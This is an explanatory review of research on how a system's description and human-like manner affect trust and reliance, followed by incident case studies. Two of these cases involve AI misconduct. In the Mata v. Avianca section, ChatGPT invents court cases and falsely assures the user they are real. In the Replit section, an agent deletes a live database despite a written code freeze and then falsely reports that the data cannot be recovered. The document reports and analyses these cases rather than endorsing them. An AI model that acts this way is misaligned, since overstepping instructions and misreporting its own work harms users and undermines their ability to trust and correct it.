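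Researchers could repeat the cover letter experiment with four videos of equal length. One would cover how the assistant works, another where its mistakes occur, a third both, and a fourth neither. If knowing where mistakes occur is what matters, people who learn this should leave fewer mistakes in their letters, whether or not they also learn how the assistant works. If explaining how the assistant works causes overtrust, people who learn both should still miss more mistakes than people who learn only where mistakes occur.

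## Experiments on how a system is described and how human it seems

Few people are taught about an AI system before they use it, but nearly everyone sees its name or advertising and notices how it talks. Researchers can test the effect of these cues by giving everyone the same system and changing only its description or manner. Some of these experiments measure what people believe about the system, and others measure how much they say they trust it. Only a few measure how much people actually rely on it, which matters most for safety.

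### Promising more or less competence

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 140 people in the United States to plan a trip with what they thought was a travel chatbot. The participants were really chatting with a customer-support worker, who looked up hotels and flights in a fixed database and did not know how the researchers had described the "bot". Four groups read that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A fifth group read no description.

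| Average rating (1–5) | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected beforehand | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability afterwards | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

People who expected little were pleasantly surprised and liked the service more. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how much it differs from their expectations. The group with no description expected almost as much as those who read about an executive or a professional (2.99), so people seem to assume that a chatbot is competent unless told otherwise.

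Warmth had a different effect. People who read the toddler or professional description, which other raters had judged warmer, were more willing to cooperate than those who read the teenager or executive description. Their conversations were also longer (101 words on average, compared with 82) and lasted about four minutes more, and they often asked extra questions to see what the bot could do.

A second study of 120 people compared five descriptions that promised increasing competence. Willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional, but results for the four descriptions above the toddler did not differ significantly from one another. Low expectations may therefore help only when they are very low, and few companies would compare their product to a toddler. Companies also have a commercial reason to promise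 high competence. When 80 other people read a description without using the bot, they rated their interest in trying it at 2.95 out of 5 if it promised high competence and 1.5 if it promised low competence.

These studies did not measure trust or how often people accepted a wrong answer. The workers performed well and apologised when the database lacked something, so participants could see the limits of the service. A language model that invents a hotel does not show its limits in this way, so a user who expected a professional has no reason to be disappointed until they find out the hotel doesn't exist.

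### The same chatbot with three motives

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about its users, another that it was manipulative, and a third that it had no motives. About half the participants talked to GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules.

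*Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that 88% of the people told that a chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives. Fewer than half of those told that it was manipulative believed it.

| Average rating of GPT-3 (1–7) | Heard it was caring | Heard it had no motives | Heard it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
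| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Effective at giving mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| Generally helpful | 4.96 | 4.24 | 4.50 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in general helpfulness is not. With ELIZA, the description made no significant difference to any of these ratings. All three groups rated its trustworthiness at about 2 out of 7, and most agreed that it often said things that made no sense. A description probably has more influence when a system's behaviour is open to interpretation, as fluent, sympathetic replies are, because a chatbot with any motive or none can produce them.

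The researchers measured belief and self-reported trust. They warn that a flattering description could lead people to follow incorrect advice, but they did not test whether anyone did.

### How an expectation can confirm itself

A language model's reply depends on the conversation so far, including the user's tone. Suppose one user has heard that a chatbot is manipulative and starts by asking what it really wants. The chatbot answers stiffly, and the user takes this as evasion and writes a colder message. Another user, who has heard that the same chatbot is caring, thanks it for listening and gets a warm reply. Each user's transcript seems to confirm what they already believed.

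Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that this feedback works in both directions, but his team's data support the negative direction better. The team used two programs to score how positive each message was. Among people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both the users' messages and the chatbot's became more negative as they talked. The users' scores fell by about 0.1 over 50 messages, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among people who thought it was caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive, though only one of the two programs showed a significant trend (p = 0.039 and p = 0.06). The users' own messages did not become more positive, though they should have if each side was encouraging the other.

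The analysis grouped people by what they thought of the chatbot after the conversation, not by what the researchers had told them before it, so even the negative trend could have arisen because bad conversations caused the belief. The group was also tiny, since its published averages all fit 16 people. Comparing conversations by the description people had heard would be a better test, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

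The mechanism is still plausible, because language models respond to tone. A user who wants to know whether a chatbot's advice is good should therefore check it elsewhere rather than judge it by how the conversation felt.

### Companion, tool or machine

Chen and colleagues found that short videos about language models changed what people believed about them. They made three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and one presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. The first experiment, in November 2024, had 470 participants, all US adults without a background in computing. Some participants watched one of the videos and others watched none. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

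People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 compared with 4.47) and for emotional capacities (2.15 compared with 1.62). Their emotional ratings were still near the bottom of the scale, so the video did not persuade most people that a chatbot has feelings. They also rated their trust in the models' output lower than people who saw the tool video did (4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77).

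The second experiment, in August 2025, also measured reliance. The 604 participants watched one of the videos or none, then answered eight difficult two-option questions using answers from an invented assistant called Theta. The researchers made half of Theta's answers wrong. Half also contradicted themselves. For example, one began with the claim that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal but later mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

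| Video | Chose the same answer as Theta |
|---|---|
| Companion | 76.6% |
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |

These differences were not statistically significant. The companion video again raised people's ratings of the AI's mental capacities, so it changed their beliefs without noticeably changing their reliance.

The machine video did affect how people treated contradictions. Participants overall followed 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its contradictory ones, while those who saw the machine video followed 87% and 57%. Explaining how language models work seems to have made these people read more critically, whereas Rismani and colleagues' explanation of a writing assistant may have had the opposite effect.

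This extra caution could not improve scores much, because the researchers had made Theta's contradictory answers right exactly as often as its consistent ones. Someone who rejects 43 of 100 contradictory answers, without knowing which are wrong, will avoid about 21 errors and reject about as many correct answers. In ordinary use, contradictions are more likely to signal error, so the same caution would be more useful.

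Milder differences in wording may have no effect. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, had 529 people read news stories that described language models in either human-like or computational terms. The wording did not change the mental capacities people attributed to the models. A five-minute video arguing that a chatbot can be a companion is a much stronger message than a few human-like phrases in a news story.

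### Attributing consciousness

Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 US adults in 2023 whether ChatGPT could be conscious. According to the University of Waterloo, two-thirds thought it had some degree of consciousness, and people who used it more were more likely to think so. But this counts everyone who answered above the lowest point on a scale from 1 to 100. In a later sample of 410 people who used the same scale, 57% answered above the lowest point, yet the median rating was only 6. Many of these people were probably declining to rule consciousness out rather than expressing a belief in it.

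The later sample comes from *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), which examined whether such beliefs affect trust. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer they believed was ChatGPT's, and could then change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task before. Participants switched 58% of the time when the advice conflicted with their first answer.

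People switched more often if they thought ChatGPT was more intelligent, meaning better able to reason, plan and remember, and slightly less often if they thought it was more capable of feelings such as happiness or fear. Belief that ChatGPT is conscious correlated weakly and negatively with switching (−0.10), but positively with how much people said they trusted ChatGPT in general (0.25). Measuring only trust would therefore have suggested that people who believe in AI consciousness rely on AI more, which they did not do in this task.

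One reason may be that different cues produce the two beliefs. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which a chatbot's reflections on itself and expressions of emotion did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. Self-reflection and emotion have little to do with whether a chatbot knows a fact such as the population of Colombia.

Colombatto and colleagues measured people's beliefs but did not try to change them, so the results are correlational. The task also could not detect harmful reliance, because someone who always switched to the advice would have scored about the same as someone who never did. Participants' first answers were right 63% of the time and the advice 62%, and when the two conflicted, each was right about half the time. The researchers add that beliefs about emotion may matter more when people want advice about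 relationships or mental health.

### Confident wording and longer explanations

A chatbot can also gain trust through its wording, without seeming to have feelings. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's confidence in an answer with the reader's. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, which users normally do not see. The reader's confidence is how likely a person thinks the answer is to be right after reading the model's explanation.

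Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to judge answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to multiple-choice or trivia questions. Most participants could not have answered the multiple-choice questions reliably themselves. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated how often the answers were right. They also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. The researchers call the first problem the calibration gap and the second the discrimination gap.

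Readers who learn a model's average accuracy can lower their estimates to match it, which corrects the overestimate. This doesn't close the other gap, because they still don't know which answers to check, like the student who accepted 80 references at random. The model's own probabilities would help them choose.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of certainty. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, so that a doubtful answer began with an expression of doubt. Readers evidently pay attention to such wording.

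The size of the overestimate may not carry over to everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers used to better performance would expect more. The models are also old, but the effect of length depends on how people read, so a newer model would not necessarily remove it.

Matching a model's wording to its confidence works only if that confidence is accurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time, and the gap grew as questions became harder. A reader who understood the wording perfectly would still overestimate the models' accuracy by nine percentage points. Steyvers and colleagues used the model's internal probabilities instead of its stated confidence, a method they describe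 as more accurate.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears to come from the user, but no better calibrated. It suggests putting the answer in the user's message before asking for the model's confidence. Both 2026 studies tested models, not readers, but they show that a developer cannot simply ask a model for its confidence and pass that on to users.

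### Do human-like beliefs lead to overreliance?

These experiments do not show that describing a system differently or making it seem more human reliably changes how much people rely on it. A caring description raised self-reported trust, but the companion video neither raised trust nor noticeably changed reliance. People who believed more strongly that ChatGPT was conscious said they trusted it more, but they were no more willing to take its advice. Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human-likeness similarly affected stated trust more than behavior.

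People can also rely on an AI too much without thinking of it as human. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, participants chose the same answer as Theta about 80% of the time when Theta was wrong. Some may have chosen the wrong answer anyway, since the researchers suspect that many had mistaken ideas about these questions. The overall rate of agreement hardly varied with the video, so any overreliance did not depend on the companion video.

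Seeing a chatbot as "human-like" can involve several beliefs, which need not have the same effect. People who thought a chatbot was intelligent were more likely to take its factual advice, but people who thought it had feelings were not. If this holds more widely, a chatbot's long, confident answers may cause more overreliance on factual questions than its talk about emotions. Apparent feelings are more plausibly a risk in personal matters, where users might follow bad advice because they think the chatbot cares about them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues came closest to testing this, but they asked participants only for ratings.

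The evidence does not rule out an effect on reliance either. The companion experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. It also used one short video followed by eight questions with nothing at stake, so its result may not apply to someone who talks to the same companion every evening for a year.

### Whether AI should seem human

One argument for human-like presentation, described in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, is that it helps people predict what a system will do. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, with matching beliefs and goals, will often predict its responses correctly without needing to know anything about tokens or training. For example, a person who asks for help with a rude email can expect a politer draft because that is what a helpful assistant would write.

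Human-like features can also keep people engaged. Colombatto and colleagues cite research in which features such as a face improved learning from educational software. In Khadpe and colleagues' study, people who expected a warm bot asked it more questions. People who ask a real AI system more questions see more of what it can and cannot do, which should help them learn its error boundary.

The main argument against making a system seem human is that human-like cues can raise trust without improving the system. Colombatto and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, none of which affected how it drove. They also cite evidence that people are slower to lose trust in a human-like system after seeing it make mistakes. This could cancel the benefit of extra exploration, since users learn from an error only if it changes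 their minds.

Thinking of a chatbot as an honest assistant also works well for predicting its tone and the kind of help it will offer, but badly for predicting invented references. An honest human assistant who could not find an article would admit it, so a user who relies on the comparison will expect the chatbot to do the same.

Separating a friendly manner from claims about ability or motive reduces the disagreement between the two sides. A travel chatbot can be warm and easy to talk to without its maker advertising it as a professional who cares about the customer, and it can still tell the customer that it has not confirmed the hotel's prices. The studies of warmth and of confident wording each support part of this approach, but they did not test the two together, so they cannot show whether a friendly tone would make users take such a warning less seriously.

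## Accidents, court cases and incidents that turned on a misunderstanding

In most experiments on trust in AI, participants lose a few cents or nothing when they accept a wrong answer. Accident reports and court records show what people did when they had much more to lose. In five well-known cases, a system behaved differently from how its user apparently expected, though something else had usually gone wrong too.

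### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control function named MCAS, which was conventional automation with a fixed rule and no machine learning. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down. In both crashes it acted on false readings from a single sensor.

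Boeing's safety assessments assumed that pilots would take "immediate and appropriate" action if this happened, according to Shepardson's (2019) Reuters report on the investigation. There was a reasonable argument for this assumption, since pilots already trained for a "runaway" stabiliser, one that keeps moving by itself, and the remedy is to cut the power to its motor whatever the cause. On this view, pilots needed only a functional model and did not need to know that MCAS existed.

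But the argument works only if pilots recognise the fault. A textbook stabiliser runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about nine seconds, stopped if the pilot trimmed the other way, and started again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. The bad sensor also set off warnings about airspeed, altitude and a stall. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser movement in a simulator, but without those other warnings. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), concerns how simultaneous alerts affect pilots. In a statement about the report, the NTSB noted that the accident crews had not responded as the design assumed.

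Boeing gave the crews almost no information about MCAS and left any description of it out of the pilots' manual. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a section on Boeing's rejection of an indicator light for MCAS and another on "A Plan to Downplay MCAS". At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. The gap in the pilots' mental models therefore resulted partly from a business decision.

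Whether a crew knew about MCAS did not alone determine whether the aircraft crashed. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew who had not heard of MCAS flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely, with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Boeing had described the fault to airlines before the Ethiopian crash in March 2019, and the Ethiopian crew also cut the power. But they were flying too fast to move the stabiliser by hand, so they turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

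Indonesian investigators also listed a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor, gaps in the maintenance records and poor coordination in the cockpit. US and French investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's actions. The NTSB's 2019 report deliberately did not analyse the pilots' actions, so we cannot tell from it how much of the blame lies with Boeing's assumption.

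### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed and following distance, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla assumed that drivers would do this and had the car remind those who took their hands off the wheel. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of 956 crashes. The agency concluded that the checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that people could use so freely, and that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do. It linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

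NHTSA sorted 467 of the crashes by type. In 211, the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. The first type suggests that drivers expected too much of Autopilot while it was on, and the second suggests that they thought it was on when it was off. A warning that "Autopilot has limits" would not help the second group, who need to know whether it is on.

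The regulator also criticised the name "Autopilot", saying that it could lead drivers to trust the system too much and that other carmakers use more cautious words such as "assist". Tesla's defenders reply that an aircraft's autopilot also needs an attentive pilot, and that the owner's manual and the car's screen both tell drivers to stay alert. The comparison with aircraft is accurate, but it helps only people who know how pilots work, because in everyday English "on autopilot" means "without paying attention".

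In December 2025 a judge in a California administrative case found Tesla's use of the name misleading, though Tesla later avoided a halt to its sales in the state. Buyers of its "Full Self-Driving" software have brought a separate class action over Tesla's advertising. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, Tesla argues there is no proof that every buyer saw the disputed statement on its website. That is a fair objection to the evidence, since an advertisement can't mislead someone who never saw it.

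An experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013) suggests that what drivers are first told about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, has a lasting effect. In a simulator, 51 people drove with the system three times over six weeks. One group had read a correct description, another a description that left out the system's weaknesses, and a third a description that included problems the system did not have. The groups' beliefs grew closer with experience, but trust fell steadily among people who had not been told about the weaknesses. Failures did not reduce trust among people who had expected them.

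Drivers in the experiment also tended to forget limits that they had read about but never experienced, which is worrying for rare hazards. An owner may read once that Autopilot can miss a stopped vehicle, drive for two years without seeing it happen, and have forgotten the limit by the time a stopped vehicle appears ahead. People could learn from failures safely in the simulator, but on a road the first failure may cause a crash.

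### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had thought the car would help him if he made a mistake.

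Tesla answered that McGee was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of the speed. If McGee expected the car to brake anyway, he misunderstood this override, which neither Autopilot's name nor its advertising would have taught him about. The override also came up in a later crash, in which a Model 3 ran into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. That finding doesn't show what the driver believed or whether they hit the wrong pedal by mistake.

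In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the Florida crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the plaintiffs' lawyer told the jury that Tesla's choice of the word "Autopilot" showed it was willing to mislead people.

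Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported. One of its objections was that jurors had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. The news site Electrek (2026) thinks Bloom was right to reject this objection, because Tesla had used those claims to sell the feature for years. If the system image includes advertising, it also includes what the chief executive says about a car.

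Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, as did the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, joined by Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Because Tesla's share of the compensation is $42.6 million, that limit would cut the total from about $243 million to about $170 million, while leaving the jury's finding on responsibility in place.

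### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, practised in New York's state courts and had little access to federal cases through his firm's research service. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and from relatives, and "falsely assumed" that it was "like a super search engine". Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what happened next in his June 2023 order in *Mata v. Avianca*.

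Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the deadline. The reply cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. He put them in a brief without having the full text of any of them, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it after checking it for style. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and did not ask him about the research.

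At the time, OpenAI warned on ChatGPT's opening screen that the chatbot might occasionally produce incorrect information, so its designers evidently expected users to allow for mistakes. But Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine, which might return a bad or outdated page but would not invent a case.

The rest of the system image supported Schwartz's belief. The fake decisions had case numbers, judges' names and citations in the right form. When he asked whether one of them, *Varghese*, was real, ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it in the main legal databases. A closer reading would have raised doubts, because *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about missing a flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". A second invented decision cites itself as a precedent.

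Schwartz looked for *Varghese* elsewhere and could not find it. Avianca's lawyers then told the court they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz testified that he had still thought "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere", and that perhaps it was unpublished or hard to get. He could keep believing this despite the evidence because real search engines sometimes return documents that others can't find.

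Castel did not accept all of this. Schwartz's first affidavit presented ChatGPT's assurances as the reason he had trusted the cases. Two weeks later he stated that the same assurances had confirmed his suspicion that the cases were fake. He had also written that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, when he had done almost no other research. LoDuca had requested more time by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. He added that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

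The false belief can explain why Schwartz filed the brief in March, but not why he stood by it in late April, after Avianca and the court had both failed to find the cases.

### Why lawyers still file invented cases

The story made news around the world. The programmer Simon Willison expected at the time that it would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) he called that assumption naive. Langham (2026) reports 11 US cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to July.

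These figures come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. He includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few more at his own discretion. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. A separate British count, which includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, reached 100 in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

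The number of cases per quarter may now be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The real drop is probably smaller, because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. In the spring, he estimated the recent rate at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, but his counts for the first two quarters are now well above that. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too.

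Charlotin mostly credits better AI for the decline. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a study of how well software can detect invented citations, found that successive GPT models did not consistently invent fewer of them. Both could be right, because a chatbot that searches a legal database before it answers may give lawyers fewer fake cases even if its language model would invent just as many without the search.

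Most of the decisions in these cases involve people representing themselves, while just over 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Someone who goes to court once in their life has no reason to read the legal press, so publicity about these cases is less likely to reach them. If they share the common belief that a chatbot looks up its answers, they can make the same mistake Schwartz did.

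There would still be plenty of cases even if nearly every lawyer had heard the story. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so if 99.9% of them had heard it, 1,300 would not have.

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects what lawyers told courts after judges or opponents found errors in their filings. Some said they did not know that AI could invent a case. Most often they blamed an assistant, and several said they had not known that the person who drafted the brief used AI. A lawyer in Louisiana had checked her citations with an AI-assisted product from the publisher Westlaw, which she mistook for Westlaw's ordinary database.

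Other lawyers knew the risk and took it anyway. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court not to cite invented cases again, then cited one at the end of the next sentence. The article also covers a Boston University experiment in which students checked ChatGPT's summaries of academic sources more often after a warning about summaries. A warning about mathematics did not significantly change how often they checked mathematical answers, and some students blamed the time limit. Lawyers with a filing deadline face similar time pressure.

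Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 in which lawyers had submitted such filings. Half of the 129 firms involved were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Large firms have staff to check citations, so this is consistent with the idea that time and support help lawyers avoid the mistake. But small firms dominate the American legal profession, and without knowing how many of them use AI, it is impossible to tell whether their lawyers make this mistake more often than others.

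The mistakes AI makes are also changing. Hicks warns that it can cite a real case for a point the case does not make, or rely on a decision that a higher court has set aside. Lawyers who correctly learned from *Mata* in 2023 that "ChatGPT invents cases" may check only that each case exists, which would not catch these errors.

### Meta AI's public feed

In April 2025, Meta released a standalone app for its AI assistant with a "Discover" feed where people could publish their conversations. Meta said when announcing the app that nothing would appear in the feed unless the user chose to post it, and posting took at least two steps, pressing a share button and then a post button on a preview screen.

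By June, journalists were finding conversations in the feed that few people would knowingly publish, including medical questions, home addresses and details of legal trouble, often next to a name or photograph. The users apparently thought they were saving a conversation or sending it to one person. In many other apps, a share button only opens a menu for choosing recipients. Users who had signed in with a public Instagram account could also publish under that identity without having associated that account with a chatbot.

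Of the five cases, this one has the weakest evidence of what users believed. Reporters mostly inferred the misunderstanding from what the posts said, and an embarrassing post can also be a joke or a bid for attention. Nobody published the share of posts that were accidental. Still, it is hard to see why someone would knowingly publish a relative's legal problems under their own name, so at least some users must have been mistaken.

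Meta soon added a notice that posts are public and that people should not include sensitive information. A similar episode at OpenAI that summer suggests a notice may not be enough. ChatGPT users who shared a conversation could tick a box to let search engines find it, and some then discovered their private conversations on Google. Either they had not read the description of the option, or they had not understood what it would mean for a personal conversation. OpenAI removed the option and conceded that it made accidental sharing too easy.

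These users were wrong about who would see their text. Lin advises asking where a product keeps information, but users also need to know who else can open it.

### The Replit agent and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent several days building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs on request. He told the agent in writing to change nothing more without his permission. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

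When a software team declares a code freeze, colleagues understand the order, and the team's systems often enforce it by rejecting new changes. Lemkin's freeze was only text that the agent read along with the rest of its input, and it did not change the agent's access to the database. Lemkin apparently expected the instruction to block changes, and he wrote afterwards that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's designers had let the agent work on the same database that the finished application used, which was safe only if the agent never ran a destructive command there.

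The agent then reported that it had "panicked" and that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could restore with a few clicks. Like ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* was real, the agent's claim was a false statement by a system about its own work, and the user could check it only by looking beyond what the system said.

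The agent's claim that it "panicked" doesn't explain why it deleted the data. When asked for an explanation, a language model produces one that suits the conversation, and people who destroy something by accident often say they panicked. News reports repeated the word widely, which may have led readers to think that agents can panic instead of showing them that this one had too much access.

Other causes contributed. Lemkin was testing how far someone could get without doing the programming himself, so he was less likely to notice that development and live data were not separate. He also kept using the agent after seeing it ignore instructions and invent data. The record consists of his posts and screenshots and the replies of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, and includes no independent investigation. But the two agree on the main facts, which Masad had good reason to dispute if he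 could. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and live databases.

### What these records can prove

A single documented case is enough to refute the claim that something cannot happen. Before 2023, a law firm might have dismissed the idea that an experienced lawyer would file six invented decisions. Case records also show the order of events, which surveys and short experiments rarely do. In *Mata*, that order shows when Schwartz was acting on his belief and when he was defending himself.

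These incidents do not show how often a false belief leads to harm. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by a company that sells legal software, divides about 40 million US court cases since January 2023 by 955 documented incidents to get one per 41,000 cases. The article acknowledges that this leaves out errors nobody caught, and the case total also includes every case in which nobody used AI. A lawyer deciding whether to check a citation needs to know how often AI-assisted briefs contain errors, and that rate could be hundreds of times higher.

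An incident caused by a false belief also does not show that the belief is dangerous in general. Suppose 45% of lawyers, like 45% of the public, thought that chatbots look up answers in a database. If the share were the same among the lawyers in Charlotin's database, the belief would not have affected their chances of being listed there. To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare them with lawyers who used AI and filed accurate briefs, but court records contain almost nothing about that second group.

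What people say about their beliefs after an accident also depends on what they stand to lose. Lawyers facing penalties do better if the court thinks they were ignorant rather than dishonest, since bad faith brings heavier penalties. A driver facing blame for a death has reason to say that he trusted the car, and the victims' lawyers have reason to agree if the manufacturer has more money than he does. Manufacturers do better if the user knew the system's limits and ignored them.

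Evidence from before the trouble started is more reliable than evidence from afterward. Schwartz typed "show me more cases" before anyone had questioned him, as a person would to a tool that finds cases. Boeing's staff discussed how to present MCAS in 2013, years before the first crash. These records serve the same purpose as the thermostat readings that Kempton compared with his interviews.

### Who is to blame?

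Castel put the responsibility on the user. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Holding lawyers responsible is practical because looking up six citations on a free website might take 15 minutes, and only the lawyer knows how much depends on them. A user who can prevent a serious harm with so little effort has a poor excuse for not checking, whatever they believed about the tool.

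Courts do not treat all mistaken users alike. Charlotin's database includes *Gharavi v. Google*, in which a lawyer cited a nonexistent case after relying on Bloomberg Law, an established research service. The court found the error inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions. Schwartz, by contrast, relied on a tool he had never used before and carried on after he failed to find *Varghese*. The two lawyers differed less in what they believed than in how good their reasons were for believing it.

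The pilots of the 737 MAX had little time to check anything because they had only seconds to make sense of several alarms. The argument for blaming the design is much stronger here. The NTSB wanted regulators to develop better ways to validate manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots will respond, which puts the burden on people who have years to test them. Boeing could also remove the danger in a way that no pilot could. According to Shepardson, it revised MCAS to compare two sensors, stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and normally act only once.

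Those who blame marketing argue that companies profit from the beliefs that later cause harm. Pfefferkorn accepts that lawyers must stand behind every word they file, but holds that vendors should not let their marketing overpower their disclaimers. She cites research by Stanford colleagues that found invented material in legal AI tools whose makers had advertised them as free of it. A lawyer who believed those advertisements got a false mental model from the vendor. It is hard, however, to prove that a particular user saw a claim, believed it and acted on it. The experiments on descriptions of AI help only partly, because they found clearer effects on what people believe than on how much they rely on a system.

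Manufacturers and their allies answer that this reasoning has no limit. The Chamber of Commerce objects that a duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry would expand product liability law. A company that must guard against every false belief may also drop useful functions that most people understand. But NHTSA's findings on Autopilot concern misuse that Tesla could foresee, and a duty to guard against that is narrower than a duty to guard against every false belief.

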